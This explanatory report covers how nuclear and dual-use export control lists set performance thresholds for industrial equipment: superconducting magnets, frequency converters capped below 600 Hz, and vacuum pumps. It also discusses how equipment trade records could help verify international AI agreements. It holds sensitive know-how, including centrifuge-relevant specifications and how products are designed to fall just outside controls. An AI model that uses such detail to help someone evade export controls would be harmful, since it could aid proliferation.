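# Listing general-purpose industrial equipment in multilateral dual-use export control regimes

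## What dual-use control lists are and how an entry is written

Dual-use items are goods, software and technologies with both civilian uses and uses in weapons or other activities that governments control. Many governments publish control lists of the more sensitive items, which companies need a licence to export. Each numbered item on a list is an entry. An entry for an industrial machine usually sets numerical limits, so a maker of vacuum pumps or machine tools can export most of its catalogue without a licence and needs one only for models above a stated performance. Most entries originate in four informal groups of supplier governments, known as regimes, whose members agree on common lists and apply them through their own laws. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group are the main regimes covering ordinary industrial machinery. The fourth regime is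 the Missile Technology Control Regime.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), or NSG, says it aims to ensure that peaceful nuclear trade does not contribute to nuclear weapons, without unjustly hindering that trade. Seven governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, the year after India's first nuclear test. The Group now has 48 members, decides by consensus and has no formal secretariat or general budget. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but members commit to applying them through national legislation.

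The Wassenaar Arrangement is broader, covering conventional arms and the dual-use goods that help a state make or improve them. It aims to prevent destabilising accumulations of both by promoting transparency and responsibility in their transfer. Molnár (2026), who heads the Arrangement's secretariat, counts 33 founding states in 1996 and 42 members today in *General Debate Statement*. The United States, Russia, India, Japan and most EU countries belong. China does not, although it is a member of the NSG. The founding text (Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996) commits members to control every item on the Arrangement's munitions and dual-use lists. The World Trade Organization (WTO) describes this commitment as politically binding, meaning that no court enforces it.

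The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons. According to its *Activities*, members license the export of 89 chemicals from which such weapons can be made, along with certain pathogens and dual-use chemical and biological equipment. Its members are 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group, 2026), and they take on no legally binding obligations. According to the group's *Introduction*, the considerations that shape members' licensing include that controls should be reasonably easy to implement and should not impede normal trade in equipment for legitimate purposes. The NSG has a similar goal, and anyone proposing a new entry in either group has to take that goal into account.

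### What a listing requires of an exporter

The regimes are not legally binding, so exporters are bound by the controls their own country applies. In the EU, the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) "implements internationally agreed dual-use controls", and the regulation that contains it applies directly in every member state. The Commission replaces the list every year, and replaced the 2025 version in November 2026. In the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), a code letter under a classification shows which regime it came from (N for the NSG's dual-use list, W for Wassenaar, A for the Australia Group). The current Wassenaar lists include changes that members agreed in December 2025, but according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, the date these take effect may vary from one member to another.

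Listing requires the exporter to seek government permission and the government to examine the buyer, but it does not ban the export. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), the government should obtain two things before it authorises a transfer. The first is a statement from the end-user saying how and where the equipment will be used. The second is an explicit assurance that neither the equipment nor any replica will be used for a nuclear explosive or a nuclear fuel cycle outside international inspection. The government should also consider whether the equipment suits the stated purpose, whether the buyer has engaged in clandestine procurement, and whether the receiving country has effective export controls. If that country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should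 also secure a promise that nobody will pass the equipment to a third country without the supplier's consent.

Each government then decides on licence applications itself, without a vote by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Members notify one another of refusals and undertake not to approve a similar transfer without first consulting the government that refused. According to the NSG, suppliers have turned down few parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. The NSG gives no figures to support this and has an interest in appearing light-handed, but the claim fits the design of the system. Most applications are meant to succeed, and honest exporters mostly face paperwork and waiting. Governments can reduce this burden with general licences, which are standing permissions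 to export listed goods to named destinations or users without a separate application.

Unlisted goods can normally be exported without a licence. The exception is a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods that are or may be meant for a prohibited use. The NSG added a catch-all control to its guidelines in 2004.

### Why the NSG has two lists

The first NSG list dates from 1978 and needs few numerical specifications. It covers nuclear material, reactors, enrichment plant and other equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. That phrase comes from the NPT, which forbids its parties to supply such equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) system of inspection and accounting. The list is usually called the Trigger List because exporting an item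 on it triggers the requirement for safeguards. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), suppliers should authorise these exports only when the receiving government formally rules out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device.

Officials decide whether an item belongs on the Trigger List by asking what its maker designed it to do. This test works well for a reactor vessel but not for the kinds of furnace, lathe or power supply that thousands of factories use, because nobody designed those for nuclear purposes, even if they could be useful in a weapons programme.

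In the early 1990s it became clear that a party to the NPT had used this gap. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) says the country pursued a clandestine weapons programme by acquiring dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build Trigger List items itself. The NSG does not name the country, but the description fits Iraq, where inspectors uncovered a nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. A committee at the NPT's 1990 review conference had already urged suppliers to coordinate controls on relevant goods that the treaty's wording left out, such as tritium. At its 1992 meeting in Warsaw, the NSG added a second set of guidelines with a list of dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive or to an uninspected fuel cycle.

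The same kind of instrument can appear on both lists. A mass spectrometer, which sorts ions by their mass, belongs on the Trigger List if its maker especially designed or prepared it to analyse samples of uranium hexafluoride gas on-line, inside a running process. A general laboratory model of certain types belongs on the dual-use list if it can measure ions of 230 atomic mass units or more with a resolution better than 2 parts in 230, which is fine enough to tell uranium-235 from uranium-238. The supplier of the second instrument needs a licence even if the buyer is a university that will use it for geology. The Group calls the Trigger List illustrative and supplies definitions to help governments interpret it. It calls the dual-use list definitive, with narrow technical wording. This makes sense because governments can't use the purpose of a dual-use item's design to separate dangerous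 goods from harmless ones, so they have to rely on measurements.

### One entry taken apart

Entry 3.A.4 on the dual-use list covers superconducting solenoidal electromagnets. These are coils of wire, wound around a cylinder, that carry current without resistance when cold enough. The entry is in the section for equipment that can help separate uranium isotopes. It applies only to magnets "having all of the following characteristics", and then lists four. Each characteristic consists of a control parameter, the property that an inspector or engineer measures, and a threshold, the value at which control begins. The table applies the four characteristics to three hypothetical magnets.

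| Control parameter | Threshold in 3.A.4 | Laboratory magnet | Long, wide magnet | Short, very wide magnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field it can create | more than 2 tesla | 12 tesla | 3 tesla | 3 tesla |
| Length divided by inner diameter | more than 2 | 300 ÷ 60 = 5 | 1,200 ÷ 500 = 2.4 | 1,500 ÷ 900 = 1.7 (fails) |
| Inner diameter | more than 300 mm | 60 mm (fails) | 500 mm | 900 mm |
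| Variation of the field over the central half of the inner volume | less than 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Listed? | | No | Yes | No |

A product is listed only if it meets all of these conditions, so adding a condition can only shrink the set of listed products. The laboratory magnet has by far the strongest field of the three, but it is not listed because the space inside it is too small. Conditions can also combine to set a limit that the entry doesn't state. A listed magnet must have an inner width of more than 300 mm and a length of more than twice that width, so it must be longer than 600 mm.

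The entry's exact wording determines which magnets it covers. "Capable of creating" a field above 2 tesla refers to what the magnet can do, so a 3-tesla magnet run at 1.5 tesla is still listed. "Greater than" excludes a magnet with an inner diameter of exactly 300 mm. A manufacturer that wants to avoid licensing could therefore offer a 300 mm model as a below-threshold version, which is a product designed or limited by its maker to stay just outside an entry. Cumulative conditions make this easier because the product has to miss only one of them.

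The four conditions are followed by an exclusion note, which exempts products that the entry would otherwise list. This note exempts magnets that are "specially designed for" medical nuclear magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners and that the supplier exports "as part of" such a scanner. The drafters evidently expected some scanner magnets to meet all four conditions, or they would not have needed the note. A magnet must meet both requirements to be exempt. The first is a design clause, which depends on what a product was designed to do, and it gives a small role to the kind of test used in the Trigger List. The second concerns the sale, so a magnet identical to a hospital's but sold to a physics laboratory stays listed.

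Under a further remark in the entry, "as part of" does not require the magnet to travel with the scanner. Separate shipments from different sources qualify, provided that the export documents clearly specify the connection. This helps an industry that buys its components from several countries. But it also means that customs officers cannot confirm the exclusion by measuring the magnet, and must rely on the exporter's documents to release ordinary medical shipments.

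Drafters can sometimes exclude harmless trade by specifying a physical property instead of naming a use. The NSG lists pulsed carbon dioxide lasers that operate at wavelengths between 9,000 and 11,000 nanometres, fire more than 250 times a second, average more than 500 watts and produce pulses shorter than 200 nanoseconds. Factories cut and weld with carbon dioxide lasers of 1,000 to 5,000 watts, well above the power threshold, but those lasers either run continuously or produce pulses longer than 200 nanoseconds, so they fail the last condition. The note that mentions them only confirms what already follows from the numbers. An entry of this kind is much more robust than one that relies on an exclusion for a named use. However, drafters must find a property that the sensitive application needs and the ordinary one lacks, and for many machines there may be no such property.

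The figures for the magnet and the lasers come from the July 2023 text. On 21 April 2026 the IAEA published a newer consolidated version, INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 2, with the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. In slides for a side event at the NPT review conference in May, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) named only one change from 2025, to the entry on turboexpanders (machines that cool gas by expanding it). It did not list the 2024 changes, so an exporter classifying a magnet today should check the four thresholds in the newer text.

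### Notes that apply to every entry

The NSG's dual-use list begins with general rules that apply to every entry. The first is that a description covers an item whether it is new or second-hand, so a factory that closes and sells its machine tools abroad needs the same licences as the company that built them.

Another rule covers listed components inside unlisted machines. Suppose a company builds the long, wide magnet from the table into a research instrument that appears on no list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that such a transfer should not defeat the object of the controls when the listed component is the "principal element" of the whole and the buyer can feasibly remove it or use it for other purposes. Governments are to judge this by quantity, value, technological know-how and any special circumstances. The rule sets no formula or percentage of value, so two governments could disagree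 about the same instrument, and the exporter has to guess how its own will decide. The rule matters a great deal for equipment that companies often ship in large assemblies, such as power and cooling plant.

The guidelines are even looser on the reverse problem, a listed machine exported in pieces. They say that transferring component parts should not defeat the controls either, and that each government will do what it can while it seeks "a workable definition for component parts". The 2023 text still lacks that definition, although the list has been in force for more than thirty years.

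### What a candidate for listing must satisfy

Most industrial products that a weapons programme could use are not on any control list, and both the NSG and Wassenaar have tests for choosing the few that should be. In circular INFCIRC/539/Rev.9, of May 2026, the NSG says that its dual-use entries cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable", without defining either word. "Significant" presumably comes from the 1992 standard of a major contribution to a weapon or an uninspected fuel cycle. "Controllable" excludes goods that a programme might need badly but that are too common, or too hard to tell apart, for licensing officers to track.

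Wassenaar's members have more detailed criteria, adopted in 1994, amended in 2004 and 2005, and reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018). To be listed, a dual-use item must first be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities, which a footnote ties to the Arrangement's own munitions list. Members should then evaluate the item against four further criteria: its "foreign availability outside Participating States", their ability "to control effectively the export of the goods", whether it is possible to write "a clear and objective specification of the item", and whether the item is already "controlled by another regime".

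If a buyer can get an equivalent machine from a country outside the Arrangement, a licence requirement makes members' exporters lose sales and stops very little. China is outside, so foreign availability is a serious objection to listing anything that Chinese factories make well. Whether an item can be controlled effectively depends on how many companies sell it, through how many dealers, and whether officials could recognise it at a port. The specification must also be clear and objective, which is why entries like 3.A.4 are written so that an exporter and an official who both measure a magnet should reach the same answer. An exclusion note that depends on intended use meets that requirement less well, but the magnet entry shows that governments accept one when the alternative is to license hospital equipment.

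Under the last criterion, an item that another regime controls should not normally qualify for Wassenaar's list unless members find that Wassenaar's purposes require additional coverage or that the two regimes' concerns differ.

None of this excludes goods simply because they are ordinary commercial products. Wassenaar has a rule that "general commercially applied materials or components should not be included", but it applies to the Sensitive List, a subset of the dual-use list reserved for key elements of advanced military capabilities. A transformer or a pump could in principle enter the basic list if it passed the tests above, though the military test looks hardest to meet for equipment several steps removed from any munition.

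### Why the question arises for AI facilities

Interest in trade in data-centre equipment comes largely from research on how governments could verify an international agreement to limit AI development. A state might sign such an agreement and then secretly build an AI facility, a data centre made mainly to train or run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments check customs data for surges in imports of AI chips "or other critical components" beyond what a region's declared facilities require. They note that a state could evade this check by making chips domestically or using older ones. Its facility would still need electrical and cooling equipment, however, and if its builders had to import that equipment, the imports would appear in customs data.

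Other proposals deal more directly with the equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres have many specialised components besides chips, and suggests that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement, includes hardware vendors and heating and cooling technicians among the people investigators might interview. Large facilities also need a lot of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts, and proposes monitoring both the grid and off-grid generation for loads of that size.

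The value of such records depends on what investigators already know. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them but identified the facilities of only 15% of the total. An NSG-style licence application would supply the missing locations, because the end-user has to state where the equipment will go. The records would be less useful for finding small clusters. According to the same paper, cooling infrastructure is the main feature that distinguishes data centres from other buildings, but a cluster equivalent to 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. A cluster that small would hardly need unusual equipment.

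Current customs records are a poor substitute for licences. A customs code, the international tariff number for a class of goods, describes the type of product and seldom its performance, so a transformer for a town and one for an AI facility may well cross the border under the same number. A list entry could in theory distinguish them by a measurement, but the verification papers contain no draft of such an entry.

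As of early December 2026, no government or regime appears to have proposed listing the power or cooling equipment of AI facilities by performance. The nearest official step is the EU's list of 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the additions to that list mainly concern chips designed for data centres and equipment for making semiconductors. One new entry covers chips of moderate computing power if their performance density is high enough, and a note limits it to chips designed for data centres. The note defines a data centre broadly, as a facility that houses and operates computing and network equipment together with "the associated power and environmental-control facilities". The licence requirement applies to the chips, and the entry mentions power and cooling equipment only to define the facility.

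## Frequency converters and the 600 Hz limit

A frequency converter changes the frequency of an electricity supply, usually to control the speed of a motor. It turns the grid's alternating current into direct current, then switches that current on and off rapidly to produce alternating current at the frequency the operator has chosen. Manufacturers also sell it as an inverter or a variable speed drive. The Danish company Danfoss says in *Wissenswertes über Frequenzumrichter* (2015) that it was the first to mass-produce converters for ordinary three-phase motors, in 1968. Converters spread partly because a motor with a varying load wastes less energy if its speed can vary too. Fuji Electric's *Inverter Selection Guide* (2023) shows them in fans, pumps, compressors, lifts, escalators, wire-drawing machines and machine tools.

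A gas centrifuge, which separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas in a fast rotor, also needs a converter because the grid's frequency is too low for its motor. The NSG therefore lists some converters in entry 3.A.1 of its dual-use list, and the EU and the United States number the same entry 3A225. The entry's main control parameter is output frequency, with a threshold of 600 Hz.

### From frequency to speed

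The current in a motor's windings creates a magnetic field that rotates, and the rotor follows it. The speed of the field depends on the supply frequency and on the number of pole pairs, the pairs of north and south magnetic poles that the windings form:

revolutions per minute = 60 × frequency ÷ pole pairs

A motor with one pole pair therefore turns at 3,000 revolutions per minute on a 50 Hz supply and at 36,000 on a 600 Hz supply. (Common induction motors lag slightly behind the field.)

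Few pumps and fans have a use for the higher speed. The rim of a fan wheel 300 mm across moves at about 47 metres per second at 3,000 revolutions per minute, but at 36,000 it would move at 565 metres per second, well above the speed of sound. The power a fan draws also rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a fan turning twelve times as fast would need about 1,700 times the power. Some compressors with small wheels run this fast, but most pumps and fans, including those in cooling plant, run on frequencies close to the grid's 50 or 60 Hz.

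Centrifuges separate isotopes better as the rotor wall moves faster. The rotor spins in a vacuum, with no air to slow it, so a small motor can keep it turning. The first version of the dual-use list, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (1992), defines the stationary windings of such motors as ring-shaped and operating in a vacuum at 600 to 2,000 Hz, with an electrical power of 50 to 1,000 volt-amperes. With one pole pair, that frequency range corresponds to 36,000 to 120,000 revolutions per minute. The 600 Hz threshold is at the bottom of this range and is twelve times the frequency of a 50 Hz grid, so much of the equipment in ordinary trade operates far below it.

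The threshold doesn't separate centrifuges from the fastest ordinary machines. A machine tool's spindle, the shaft that turns the cutter, has to spin quickly when the cutter is small. The edge of a 2 mm cutter moves at 19 metres per minute at 3,000 revolutions per minute, but 226 metres per minute at 36,000. A workshop that engraves moulds may therefore need the same output frequency as a centrifuge plant, and no other condition in 3.A.1 reliably distinguishes them. Pye (2015), in *EU targets high frequency drives*, also counts certain medical diagnostic equipment among the harmless uses.

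Frequency is also an imperfect substitute for speed. A motor with ten pole pairs needs 600 Hz to turn at only 3,600 revolutions per minute, so the entry can cover a converter even if nothing connected to it spins very fast. But an official can measure output frequency on the converter alone, whereas a threshold in revolutions per minute would depend on the buyer's motor, which the exporter may never see.

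### The conditions in 3.A.1

In the July 2023 text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists frequency changers (its term for converters) and generators that are "usable as a variable frequency or fixed frequency motor drive" and have all of these characteristics:

- multiphase output providing a power of 40 VA or more;
- operation at a frequency of 600 Hz or more;
- frequency control better than 0.2%.

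The entry's opening words limit it to equipment that can drive a motor. A product's commercial name makes no difference. According to a technical note, generators, electronic test equipment and ordinary AC power supplies may all be covered. Converters especially designed or prepared for gas centrifuges fall under the stricter Trigger List instead.

The "multiphase" condition excludes power supplies with a single-phase output. Large motors and centrifuge motors both use several currents, staggered in time, to make the magnetic field rotate. Almost any industrial motor drive has a multiphase output, so the condition mainly excludes laboratory and household power supplies.

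The 40 VA power limit excludes very little. Many laptop chargers supply more than that, and the smallest model in one series from Lenze, a German manufacturer, is rated at 0.37 kilowatts, about nine times the limit. The limit has to be low because centrifuge motors are small. The windings in the 1992 definition start at 50 VA, so a limit of 1,000 VA, for example, would have exempted converters able to run one or several centrifuges. An upper limit would not help either, because a plant could run many centrifuges from one large converter.

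Frequency control matters because the motors in the 1992 definition are synchronous, so they turn in step with the supply. The condition excludes converters whose output frequency drifts by more than 0.2%, which at 600 Hz is 1.2 Hz, or 72 revolutions per minute for a motor with one pole pair. It doesn't specify how long the frequency must hold, whereas the entries for direct-current power supplies on the same list specify stability over eight hours. An exporter and an official could therefore test the same converter over different periods.

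For at least one manufacturer, only the frequency limit separates controlled converters from uncontrolled ones. KEB's *Authorisation requirement according to goods list item 3A225* (2022) states that all the German company's converters meet the power and accuracy conditions, but only some reach the frequency limit. Because a converter must meet every condition to be controlled, a condition that nearly every product meets is harmless but doesn't reduce the number of licences.

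### Converters inside other machines

Many converters are shipped inside a larger product. Under a note to 3.A.1, the entry covers converters intended for specific industrial machinery or consumer goods, such as machine tools and vehicles, only if they still meet all the conditions when removed. The NSG's general rule on listed components inside unlisted machines also applies.

A milling machine might have a spindle converter that reaches 1,000 Hz. If the converter works only with that machine's controls and can't meet the conditions for listing on its own, it is not listed. If it can meet them on its own, the exporter has to judge whether it is the principal element of the machine. It probably isn't, since it is a small part of the machine's value, so the exporter could ship the machine without a licence for the converter. The same converter would need a licence if shipped later as a spare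 part.

This was not obvious to the industry when the current wording entered EU law. In April 2015 Pye called it somewhat unclear whether the rules covered only separate drives or also products containing them. Most of the industry thought they covered both. The president of Control Techniques, a drive manufacturer, agreed and told businesses to apply for licences for controlled drives and for machines that incorporate them. The NSG's note gives a narrower answer, but a machine builder has to know both the entry and the general rule to find it.

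### How the 2013 text widened the entry

The original entry lasted about twenty years. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) prints the new entry beside the old one, whose numbers are the same as in 1992.

| Feature | 1992 text | 2013 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No condition | Usable as a motor drive | Narrower |
| Power | Multiphase, 40 W or more | Multiphase, 40 VA or more | Slightly wider |
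| Frequency | Capable of operating between 600 and 2,000 Hz | Operating at 600 Hz or more | Wider at the top |
| Total harmonic distortion | Below 10% | No condition | Wider |
| Frequency control | Better than 0.1% | Better than 0.2% | Wider |
| Related software | Not listed | Listed | Wider |

The change of unit from watts to volt-amperes slightly widens the power condition. Watts measure the power that does useful work, while volt-amperes are voltage multiplied by current, and a converter's volt-ampere figure is never lower than its watt figure. A converter supplying 50 VA but only 35 W was outside the old entry but meets the new power condition.

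Removing the 2,000 Hz ceiling probably affected few products, because a converter that can reach 3,000 Hz can usually also run at 1,000 Hz and so met the old condition. The change does make clear that converters built only for frequencies above 2,000 Hz meet the frequency condition too.

The distortion condition was more important. Total harmonic distortion measures how far an alternating current departs from a smooth wave. Industrial drives build their output from pulses, and without a filter the resulting voltage is rough, so many of them would have failed a 10% limit. Dropping the condition probably brought more ordinary drives under control than any other change. It also removed one of the few properties that might have distinguished a high-quality power supply from a factory drive. The 1992 text had also used distortion to exclude converters that belong on the Trigger List, namely those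 specially designed for centrifuge motors and having, among other things, distortion below 2%.

The reasons for the new numbers are harder to establish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached* (2014), the rule that put the changes into US law, traces them to the NSG's 2012 meeting in Seattle and to a fundamental review of both lists that began in 2010. Its passage on converters describes each change but doesn't explain why 0.1% became 0.2% or why the distortion limit was removed.

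Other changes from the review suggest a possible reason. The review raised the maximum centrifuge diameter on the Trigger List from 400 to 650 mm, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's explanation of later amendments. The 2013 circular made the same change for machines that wind composite tubes, cut the minimum tube length from 600 to 300 mm, and lowered the strength at which maraging steel, a material for centrifuge parts, becomes listed. The members evidently thought a centrifuge programme might build or buy a wider range of items than they had previously assumed. They may also have thought a programme would be willing to run its motors on a rougher and less steady power supply, but this is an inference.

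Lenze's *EC dual-use regulation* tells customers that they now need export authorisation for inverters that previously needed none. Pye likewise concluded that an apparently minor amendment had brought a much wider range of products under control. The threshold stayed at 600 Hz throughout.

### When software sets the limit

The highest frequency a converter can produce depends on its software as well as its transistors, so a maker can sell the same hardware with different maximum frequencies. This raises the question of whether an entry based on measurement should apply to the maximum the hardware could reach or the one the customer receives.

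The 2013 text includes a note, rather than another numerical limit, under which each government decides whether a particular converter meets the conditions, "taking into account hardware and software constraints". The wording of the frequency condition also supports considering these constraints. It refers to converters "operating at" 600 Hz or more, whereas the magnet entry covers products "capable of creating" a certain field and the 1992 converter entry also used "capable of". A converter whose transistors could support 1,000 Hz can therefore stay unlisted if its software reliably limits it to 599 Hz.

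The note does not specify how secure the software limit has to be. One government could accept a setting that the maker promises not to change, while another could require a limit that the customer can't alter. The US rule is no more precise. It requires only that exporters consider both kinds of constraint. This falls short of the clear and objective specification that Wassenaar's criteria call for. But a fixed test for software locks would soon be out of date, and would be hard to write for every maker's design.

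Two software entries cover upgrades made after a converter is sold. Entry 3.D.2 covers software, and encryption keys or codes, specially designed to enhance or release the performance of an unlisted converter so that it meets the conditions of 3.A.1. Entry 3.D.3 covers software specially designed to enhance or release the performance of a converter that is already listed. An exporter can ship a performance-limited, unlisted converter without a licence, but because of 3.D.2 needs one to send the software, key or code that later lifts the limit, even if it is only a few lines long. Entry 3.D.1, which covers software specially designed for using certain listed equipment, has included converters since the same revision.

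A licence to export a listed converter also covers the minimum software the same user needs to install, run, maintain or repair it, but not source code. Later corrections of defects need no new licence, provided they do not improve the converter's performance. A manufacturer therefore has to check the list before sending an update that raises the converter's output.

Software controls are harder to enforce than hardware controls because customs officers can inspect a crate but don't see a file sent by email. The entries do give prosecutors a clear offence to charge and honest companies a clear rule to follow. In a country with weak controls, whether a converter's frequency cap holds depends mostly on the manufacturer's engineering.

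### Versions capped at 599 Hz

Manufacturers responded to the wider entry by selling versions that stay below the threshold, and they openly cite export controls as the reason. Danfoss tells users of one range that it limits output to 590 Hz "due to export control regulations". Lenze's *Dual-use regulation* lists the series that the company caps at 599 Hz and states that these can be sold without an explicit export licence. Beckhoff's *Dual Use* notice for its AX5000 series explains which digit in the product code marks a drive as dual-use or not. A notice for another Beckhoff series, also titled *Dual Use*, gives that series' maximum frequency as 599 Hz on delivery. The practice extends to large equipment. Siemens sets a standard maximum of 550 Hz in one control mode for a family that includes converters of more than 315 kilowatts.

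| Maker and product | Maximum in the capped version | Timing | Higher-frequency version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Techniques Unidrive M (Pye) | 550 Hz | From its launch in 2012 | Company capped most, not all, of its drives |
| Kollmorgen AKD and Servostar (Pye) | 599 Hz (open-loop limit) | Products shipped after 31 December 2014 | Not stated |
| Lenze i700 | 599 Hz | From mid-2015 | Yes, under conditions |
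| Lenze 8400 series | 599 Hz | During 2017 | Not stated |
| Beckhoff AX5000 | Below 600 Hz | Some older units remain listed | Yes, with its own product code |
| KEB converters | 599 Hz on capped series | In place by 2022 | Yes |

Lenze gave up 70% of the standard i700's frequency range by limiting it to 599 Hz. The previous maximum was 1,999 Hz, according to Lenze's *Motor control*. Customers with special applications could still order the old version subject to conditions. Most users will never notice the difference, because a motor with one pole pair still turns at 35,940 revolutions per minute at 599 Hz. Danfoss gave up even less useful performance with its water and wastewater range, since pumps have little use for hundreds of hertz.

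KEB says that customers can't change the limit on a capped model and that the converter switches off its output if the frequency exceeds 599 Hz. Lenze says it keeps the firmware of the capped and uncapped i700 separate so that customers can't load one version's firmware onto the other. Both companies benefit if licensing offices accept these claims. But a manufacturer that sells thousands of drives abroad also has a strong reason to make its cap effective, because a government that stopped trusting it could treat the whole series as listed.

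Caps of this kind mostly serve the purpose of the entry, though they can look like evasion. The magnet maker in the earlier example could reduce a diameter from just over 300 mm to exactly 300 mm and still sell almost the same capability. A converter capped at 599 Hz, however, only approaches the lower end of the range that the NSG associated with centrifuge motors in 1992, and cannot produce the frequencies from there up to 2,000 Hz. As long as the cap holds, the control keeps most of the sensitive capability out of unlicensed trade without requiring a licence for every pump drive.

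Caps also make the remaining applications more informative. Before the caps, a buyer might receive a 1,999 Hz drive because that was the standard model. Now a buyer who wants more than 599 Hz usually has to request it, and the maker and the licensing office can ask which machine needs it. Many of these buyers will run spindles, so the request alone proves nothing, but the office can spend its time on a smaller group of customers who all want the listed performance.

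A capped drive remains subject to catch-all controls, and KEB warns that it may also need authorisation because of sanctions or the destination country.

### General licences for the rest

Companies that need more than 599 Hz can sometimes use a general licence instead of applying for individual ones. Germany's licensing office, BAFA, created one for frequency converters, dated 1 December 2014, the month the wider entry took effect in the EU. BAFA's *Bekanntmachung über die Änderung der Allgemeinen Genehmigung Nr. 17 (Frequenzumwandler)* (2022) extended it for a year and removed Russia from the permitted destinations. A version in force from April 2024, translated in Respectus' *Allgemeine Genehmigung Nr. 17* (2024), also covers capacitors.

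Austria has a similar arrangement. The general authorisation reproduced in JUSLINE's *Nationale Allgemeingenehmigung für Frequenzumwandler* (2023) covers exports of listed converters and some related software, except to Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, and to the countries named in a separate annex. The government can therefore treat a high-speed drive for a machine shop in a low-risk country differently from the same drive going to Pakistan, something it could not do with a frequency threshold alone.

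## Vacuum pumps, pressure transducers and limits on materials

A gas centrifuge's rotor spins in a vacuum, so an enrichment plant needs pumps to remove the air and gauges to measure the remaining pressure. Many ordinary factories need them too. The U.S. Department of Energy's *HRP Training Aid*, an illustrated guide to recognising controlled pumps, lists chipmaking, electron-beam welding and water treatment as civilian uses of pumps, and reports hundreds of major manufacturers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group defines the large vacuum pumps it controls by size and performance, much as it does converters. For some smaller pumps and for pressure gauges, it also sets conditions on the materials that the gas touches.

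### Large vacuum pumps

In the July 2023 text, entry 3.A.8 covers vacuum pumps with all of these characteristics:

- an input throat size of 380 mm or more;
- a pumping speed of 15 cubic metres per second or more;
- the ability to produce an ultimate vacuum better than 13.3 millipascals (mPa).

The throat is the opening through which gas enters the pump, and pumping speed is the volume of gas that passes through it each second. Ultimate vacuum is the lowest pressure the pump can reach, so "better" means lower. The 13.3 mPa threshold is converted from a round number in an older unit, one ten-thousandth of a torr, and is about one eight-millionth of atmospheric pressure.

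The table applies the conditions to five pumps. The first three are hypothetical, and the other two are real models from the U.S. Department of Energy's guide. The guide does not give the throat size or pumping speed of the Varian HS-20, but it classifies the model under the US control number for this entry, which implies that the pump meets both thresholds.

| Pump | Throat | Pumping speed | Ultimate vacuum | Listed in 3.A.8? |
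|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pump | 100 mm (fails) | 0.3 m³/s (fails) | 0.0001 mPa | No |
| Coating-plant pump | 400 mm | 8 m³/s (fails) | 0.001 mPa | No |
| Large mechanical pump | 500 mm | 16 m³/s | 50 mPa (fails) | No |
| Varian HS-20 | Meets threshold | Meets threshold | 0.00001 mPa | Yes |
| Normetex 600 | Not given | 0.17 m³/s (fails) | Below 8,000 mPa (probably fails) | No |

The laboratory pump produces an excellent vacuum but is far too small. Speed is the hardest condition for most high-vacuum pumps, because at very low pressure a pump can't draw gas in. It can only catch the molecules that happen to fly into its throat. Nitrogen molecules at room temperature move at about 471 metres per second on average, and a quarter of that figure gives the greatest volume that can cross each square metre of opening per second:

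maximum pumping speed = 118 m/s × area of the throat

A throat 380 mm across has an area of 0.113 square metres, so even a pump that caught every molecule would reach only 13.4 cubic metres per second. To reach 15 cubic metres per second, such a pump would need a throat of at least 403 mm, and real pumps need more because some molecules bounce back out. Any high-vacuum pump that meets the speed condition therefore also meets the throat condition, and removing the latter would add few pumps to the list, if any. The throat condition is still useful because nobody can measure pumping speed at a port, but a customs officer can measure the throat with a tape measure and clear any pump narrower than 380 mm.

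The entry also specifies how to test the other two conditions, whereas the converter entry gives no test method for frequency control. Pumping speed is measured with nitrogen or air, and ultimate vacuum with the pump's input blocked off. A manufacturer's speed figure for water vapour therefore doesn't count. This matters for cryogenic pumps, which freeze gas onto very cold surfaces and usually remove water vapour much faster than nitrogen.

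### Scroll pumps and the gas they carry

A size limit is much less useful when a weapons programme needs machines of ordinary size. The Normetex 600 pump moves 600 cubic metres an hour, one ninetieth of the speed threshold in 3.A.8, but the U.S. Department of Energy says it is used to pump corrosive gases, including uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges separate. Lowering the threshold enough to cover this pump would also cover many factory pumps that never handle corrosive gases.

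Entry 3.A.9 covers bellows-sealed scroll compressors and vacuum pumps that can take in 50 cubic metres of gas an hour or more and compress it by a ratio of 2:1 or greater. The entry applies only if every surface that touches the process gas is made of aluminium, aluminium oxide, stainless steel, nickel, phosphor bronze, fluoropolymers (plastics such as Teflon), or an alloy of aluminium or nickel.

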